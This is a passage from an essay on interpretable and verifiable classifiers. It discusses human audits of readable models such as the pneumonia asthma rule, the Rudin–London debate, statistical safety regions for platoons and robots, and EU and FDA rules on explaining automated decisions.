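| 4 | | warning about the unusual layout | no significant difference |

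Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. They also considered anchoring, where people who had correctly guessed the model's high price then stayed close to it. Distraction seems the better explanation, because in the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the model's price, and the effect still appeared when people weren't warned. People who had already priced the flat themselves, or had read a warning, were presumably more likely to have noticed the layout.

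The participants were members of the public who saw only linear models of flats in a single neighbourhood. Doctors or engineers might behave differently. The researchers themselves did use the weights to find the model's faults, but they were looking for inputs on which the formula would fail, whereas the participants were pricing flats. The researchers saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and designed the unusual flats accordingly.

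### How people caught the asthma rule

The best-known success of a readable model is the pneumonia case from the first section. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared several kinds of model to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program learned explicit rules from the data, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

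In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the modellers were the first to question the rule, since doing so takes no medical training. People who retell the story often credit the doctors with catching the mistake. The modellers raised the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors explained that hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively and that those patients probably also noticed breathing problems early and came in sooner.

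The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired this, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care that made them look safe. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients because anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

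This rule was easy to catch because it concerned a single feature that everyone understands, its direction was the opposite of what people expected, and the project included doctors who knew how hospitals treat such patients. If the program had called the feature x2, or if asthma had lowered the predicted risk only in combination with two blood values, the modellers might have seen no reason to question it. Without the doctors, they might have mistaken the rule for a discovery or for noise.

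Recognizing that the rule was faulty also required knowing what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. The same pattern is dangerous in a model used to decide who gets that care.

### Faults that are harder to see

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

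log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model had 56 such terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest.

The asthma pattern appeared again. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got care sooner. Nobody had recognised these two patterns in the 1990s, when the rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suggest investigating such terms and, if earlier care does explain them, setting them to zero or redrawing them. Caruana advises against deleting the features before training, presumably because the model could then learn the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing, where it is harder to spot.

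Other curves were harder to judge. Risk rises with age, as expected, but with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect changes in activity and health insurance after retirement. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell, even with the exact curve. Such jumps can matter, and *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses the same kind of model to look for them, because its boosted trees can detect sudden changes that smoother models miss. But a reader who would immediately question a curve that sloped the wrong way may have no opinion about whether there should be a jump at 86.

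### Doctors audit an intensive care model

The pneumonia case became famous because people found the fault, so we can't use it to estimate how often they miss one. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) did a more systematic audit in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*. They built an additive model from 15,589 stays at a German university hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it.

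To keep the inspection manageable, they limited the model to at most 80 curves and 20 heat maps. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed beforehand on a list of possible problems. They then went through the terms one at a time, settling what each one meant, checking it for the listed problems, and then deciding whether to keep it. This procedure had them examine the rule itself, which the people pricing flats had no reason to do.

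The team removed the terms it judged problematic, and Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can help find and remove such terms. The final model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.665 for boosted trees that people could not read. An earlier version with 80 curves, before the inspection, had scored 0.681. Removing the terms barely changed the score, but this doesn't show that the doctors removed the right ones. Removing a faulty rule can lower the score, since the asthma rule would have helped a model on test data from the same hospitals. The score can also stay the same when a correct rule is removed.

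Nobody knew beforehand which terms were faulty, so there is no way to count the faults the doctors missed or the sound terms they threw out. A researcher could measure both by planting known faults in a readable model, as Zhong and colleagues planted rules in their networks, and asking doctors to find the faults.

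## Whether classifiers must be reconstructed or only tested

Doctors could look for faulty terms in the intensive care model because they could read it, but nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers disagree about how much protection such reading offers. Some want every classifier that makes high-stakes decisions to be readable, while others would accept an opaque one if tests show that its labels are accurate.

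### Readable from the start

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining opaque classifiers with surrogates. A surrogate that matched the classifier on every event could replace it. Any other surrogate misdescribes some decisions, and users don't know which.

Her second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate, at least when the features are meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess defendants, based on more than 100 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin also argues more generally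 that when data are noisy, so many different models fit them almost equally well that at least one is probably readable.

Rudin also wants people to be able to catch everyday mistakes. If a clerk mistypes a COMPAS input, a defendant can hardly tell whether the error changed her score. With the short list, she only has to check her sex, age and number of prior offences.

Her proposal, which is narrower than her title, is that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable ones are.

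The hospital models in the previous section support the premise about accuracy, since both did slightly better than unreadable competitors. The seismic classifier doesn't, because its readable version was much less accurate than the best random forest.

Critics can also reply that a readable model helps only if people read it well. Most people in Siu and colleagues' study approved rules that allowed the robots to lose, and seeing a model's weights made people less likely to correct an absurd price. These results weaken Rudin's case but don't reverse it, because a person who can't read the rule can't find the fault by inspection.

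A person reading the pump monitor's rules can notice that the cavitation rule is missing before any pump has failed, but can't tell from the rules that the temperature sensor reads ten degrees low. The test "T > 80" would look sensible while overheated pumps passed as normal, and only a comparison with real pumps would show the problem.

### Accuracy before explanation

London (2019) defends such comparisons in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He points out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

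London adds that explanations in medicine are often wrong. Theories about how a disease works are incomplete, and treatments that made sense in theory have proved useless or harmful in trials. People who read a readable classifier may also mistake an association for a cause. He concludes that a general requirement for explanation is unfounded and could harm patients if it leads hospitals to choose less accurate systems. He would instead restrict each system to the tasks for which researchers have verified its accuracy.

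The obvious reply is that a clinical trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use a drug, while a test set of old records measures how well a classifier predicts what happened under the care that patients received at the time. The pneumonia network would have passed such a test with its asthma pattern intact. London's condition, taken strictly, would have stopped the hospital from using the network for triage, because nobody had verified it for that purpose. But verifying it would have required a trial in which some asthma patients might have lost the care they needed, whereas reading the rule took one meeting.

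Rudin and London disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Rudin's rule applies when a readable model is equally accurate and London's warning applies when it is less accurate. They still disagree about how often readability requires giving up accuracy, and about who has to show that it does. The pneumonia project gives some support to each. In the 1990s, the team gave up a lot of accuracy by choosing logistic regression over a neural network. By 2015, better methods had produced a readable model about as accurate as the network had been.

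### Validating outputs

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose that regulators favor testing. They argue that regulators have relied too much on explanations, which can be unreliable, expensive, or so persuasive that users stop checking the model's advice. By "validation" they mean checking that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, which can be done for any type of model without knowing its rule.

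They sort systems into four groups:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | reliable and understandable, such as a linear regression for managing stock | reliable but inscrutable, such as many deep learning systems |
| **Not valid** | provisional; suitable for trials in a regulatory sandbox | most dangerous; needs audits and stress tests, and sometimes a ban |

For high-risk systems, they want independent bodies to run tests both before and after release. Testing after release can catch changes in the world that a single inspection of the rule would miss. If the factory switches to a new type of pump, the monitor's rule will look the same as before, but its error rate may rise.

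It is difficult to decide which opaque systems belong in the "valid" group. The pneumonia network and the pump monitor would both have qualified on their test results. A regulator who doesn't know the rule has to guess which regions need extra tests. For the pump, she would have to think of cavitation without having seen the leaf that doesn't account for it.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel concede part of this. They write that opacity makes it hard to trace an error or bias to its source, that the emphasis on validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable. They also leave open how far anyone can assess validity, especially in systems that change. Their criticism of explanations applies mostly to those added to an opaque model afterwards, which Rudin also rejects.

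### A statistical guarantee for a region

An engineer who hasn't read a classifier's whole rule can still do more than report its average accuracy. She can trust its "safe" label only in a region where she has a bound on the errors. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose such a region.

Suppose a classifier calls an event safe when its score f(x) is below zero. Adding a number ρ to every score gives an adjustable version:

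safe if f(x) + ρ < 0

A larger ρ makes the test stricter and the safe region smaller. To choose ρ, the engineer needs a calibration set, a collection of events with known true labels that she did not use for training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the unsafe events in the calibration set.
2. For each one, find the value of ρ at which the classifier would stop calling it safe. This is −f(x).
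3. Sort these values from largest to smallest.
4. Set ρ to the r-th value on the list, where r depends on the size of the calibration set and the guarantee she wants.

The linear pump monitor computes the score 0.06T + 0.5V − 6 and treats a negative score as normal. Suppose the engineer inspects 93 pumps and finds four faulty ones, with scores of −2.1, −1.4, −0.6 and 0.3. The list of negated scores is 2.1, 1.4, 0.6, −0.3. With r = 2, she sets ρ to the second value, 1.4, so the monitor now returns "normal" only when 0.06T + 0.5V is below 4.6. The faulty pump with a score of −2.1 is still classified as normal.

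The theorem says how far she can generalise from this. Let n be the number of calibration events, ε the highest acceptable risk and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails because the calibration set was unrepresentative. If

Σ(i from 0 to r − 1) C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr(x is unsafe and x is in the region) ≤ ε

The sum is the chance of drawing fewer than r bad events when each draw is bad with probability ε. With n = 93, r = 2 and ε = 5%, this chance is just under 5%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future readings will come from faulty pumps that the monitor classifies as normal.

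This works for any classifier that outputs a score, including a deep neural network, without anyone having to read the weights. It differs from formal verification, which proves what label a network gives but not whether that label is correct.

### Braking in a platoon

Carlevaro and colleagues tested the method on platoons, lines of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. In each simulation the leader brakes, and the classifier predicts whether any two neighbouring vehicles will collide. Its features include the number of vehicles, their weights and speeds, the distances between them, the braking force, and the quality of the radio link. Speeds ranged from 10 to 90 km/h and distances from 4 to 9 metres.

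They ran 20,000 simulations and used 3,000 for training. With δ set to one in a million, a standard formula gives the size of the calibration set. In all three cases below, it also gives r = 52, so 51 collisions remain in the region during calibration. The last two columns cover three types of classifier with nine settings each.

| Highest acceptable risk ε | Calibration events | Safe calibration events in the region | Collision rate reported on test data |
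|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,320 | 825 to 5,378 | 1% to 4% |
| 5% | 2,064 | 486 to 953 | 0% to 8% |
| 10% | 1,032 | 357 to 597 | 6% to 16% |

The choice of classifier greatly affects how useful the region is. At the 1% level, the best classifier accepted more than six times as many safe events as the worst, although the same guarantee applies to both.

Some of the collision rates are higher than ε, which should almost never happen if the failure probability is one in a million. The table in the paper labels them as the probability that an event is a collision and lies in the region. Some may instead be the share of collisions among the events inside the region, which can be much higher:

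Pr(unsafe, given that x is in the region) = Pr(unsafe and in the region) / Pr(in the region)

The smallest region at the 1% level contained 825 safe calibration events and 51 collisions. These collisions were 0.5% of all calibration events but almost 6% of those in the region. The theorem limits only the first percentage, though Carlevaro and colleagues describe it as if it limited the second.

The original pump monitor's missed faults made up only 0.4% of the logged readings, so it could meet a 1% limit without any adjustment, even though it misclassified 40% of the readings at low pressure and high vibration. The engineer can fix this by drawing her calibration readings only from that region. The limit would then apply to missed faults as a share of readings there, because the guarantee covers the population that the calibration readings come from. She would still have to find enough pumps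 running in those rare conditions.

### Describing the safe region by rules

In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation Through Explainable Safety Regions*, Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) describe safety regions with short rules, because a region defined by an opaque score is still opaque. They ran 10,000 simulations in which 20 small robots shuttled back and forth along two crossing paths, and trained a classifier to recognise the runs without collisions.

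Its features describe how evenly the robots are spread out. At each moment, the researchers connect robots at ever greater distances until all of them belong to one group, and record the distance at which each separate group joins another. If pᵢ is each distance's share of the total, the spread is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Distances of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8 give H = 1.25, while five equal distances would give 1.61. Low values mean some robots are bunched together and others are far from them. The classifier receives the mean and median of H over the whole run, plus two measures of how much H varied.

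The researchers set ε at 10% and built a safety region as in the platoon study. They then applied Anchors to events just inside the region's boundary. Anchors searches for simple conditions that nearly always give the same label, and it returned two rules: mean H above 2.68 and median H above 2.68. The rules covered 79% of the runs that the region accepted and none that it rejected. They covered 69% of the runs that were actually collision-free and 9% of those with collisions.

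Because the rules stayed inside the region in this test, the region's guarantee also applies to them. Shrinking a region can't increase the probability that an event is both unsafe and inside it. This avoids the usual trouble with surrogates, because a rule that is too strict excludes some safe events but adds no dangerous ones. This doesn't hold for every set of rules. When the researchers chose the region with a related method, conformal prediction, the rules covered every collision-free run but also 26% of the runs with collisions.

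An engineer can understand a rule that robots should stay evenly spread, but she can apply it only after a run has ended. Rules about settings she can choose in advance, such as each robot's safety margin, were less reliable. They covered 73% of the collision-free runs but also 29% of the runs with collisions. Toscano-Duran and colleagues leave finding settings that produce a safe spread to future work.

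### What the guarantee assumes about the future

The theorem requires calibration events to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future events. The pump monitor takes a reading every minute, so 93 consecutive readings from one pump cover only about an hour and a half and are far from independent. A platoon guarantee based on simulations may not hold on real roads, where drivers might brake on ice or load their lorries differently.

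Using the classifier can change the distribution. In the pneumonia case, calibrating on the old records would have put asthma patients in the low-risk region, and the guarantee would have failed once the hospital started sending them home.

### What the EU lets a person ask

Institutions also have to decide what people are entitled to check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

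The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in such cases to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked what this means. Its expert thought the woman should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check this information. This amounts to everything needed to reconstruct the rule.

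The CJEU took a different approach in its ruling of 27 February 2025. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the woman can understand how it used her data and contest the decision. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from giving an explanation.

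The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, she could be told, "With no missed payments in the past two years, you would have passed." This is easy to understand and gives her something to dispute, but it covers only her case and reveals little about how the rule applies to others.

The words "actually applied" also limit how far an explanation may be simplified. An explanation from a surrogate model that cites a plausible reason the classifier didn't use would be intelligible but would describe a different procedure. The judgment sets no minimum fidelity, so national courts will have to decide how closely an explanation must match the classifier's procedure.

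A company that claims a trade secret must still give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access, as Austrian law did. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

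### What a US clinician must be able to review

In the United States, a similar test helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance, explains how the agency interprets this condition. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The FDA lists it as final, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

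The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating what the software is for, which patients it covers and what inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language what data they used, how the algorithm works in general and how it performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the software should point out relevant unknowns, such as a missing test result.

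This requires less than reconstruction. A doctor could learn that a developer used machine learning on records from three hospitals, and that nobody tested the resulting model on children, and still be unable to work out any of its labels. The FDA says it helps to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches and doesn't require a readable model. Much of what the doctor reviews is evidence from testing, which London would consider the right thing to examine.

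As in the EU, more disclosure is not always better. The FDA wants developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the doctor. The doctor must also be able to understand the information, however complex or secret the software is.

The clinician also needs time to check the software's advice. The FDA doesn't consider the condition met when a decision is urgent, because people under time pressure are more likely to over-rely on automated advice. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from a few ordinary measurements may escape regulation as a device, but the same software would not if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical.

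Software that fails the test remains a medical device under the agency's oversight, so an opaque classifier can still reach patients. Readability alone doesn't guarantee an exemption, because software that analyses medical images is a device regardless.

The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The experiments with New York flats suggest that such tests would be more informative if they included some bad recommendations.
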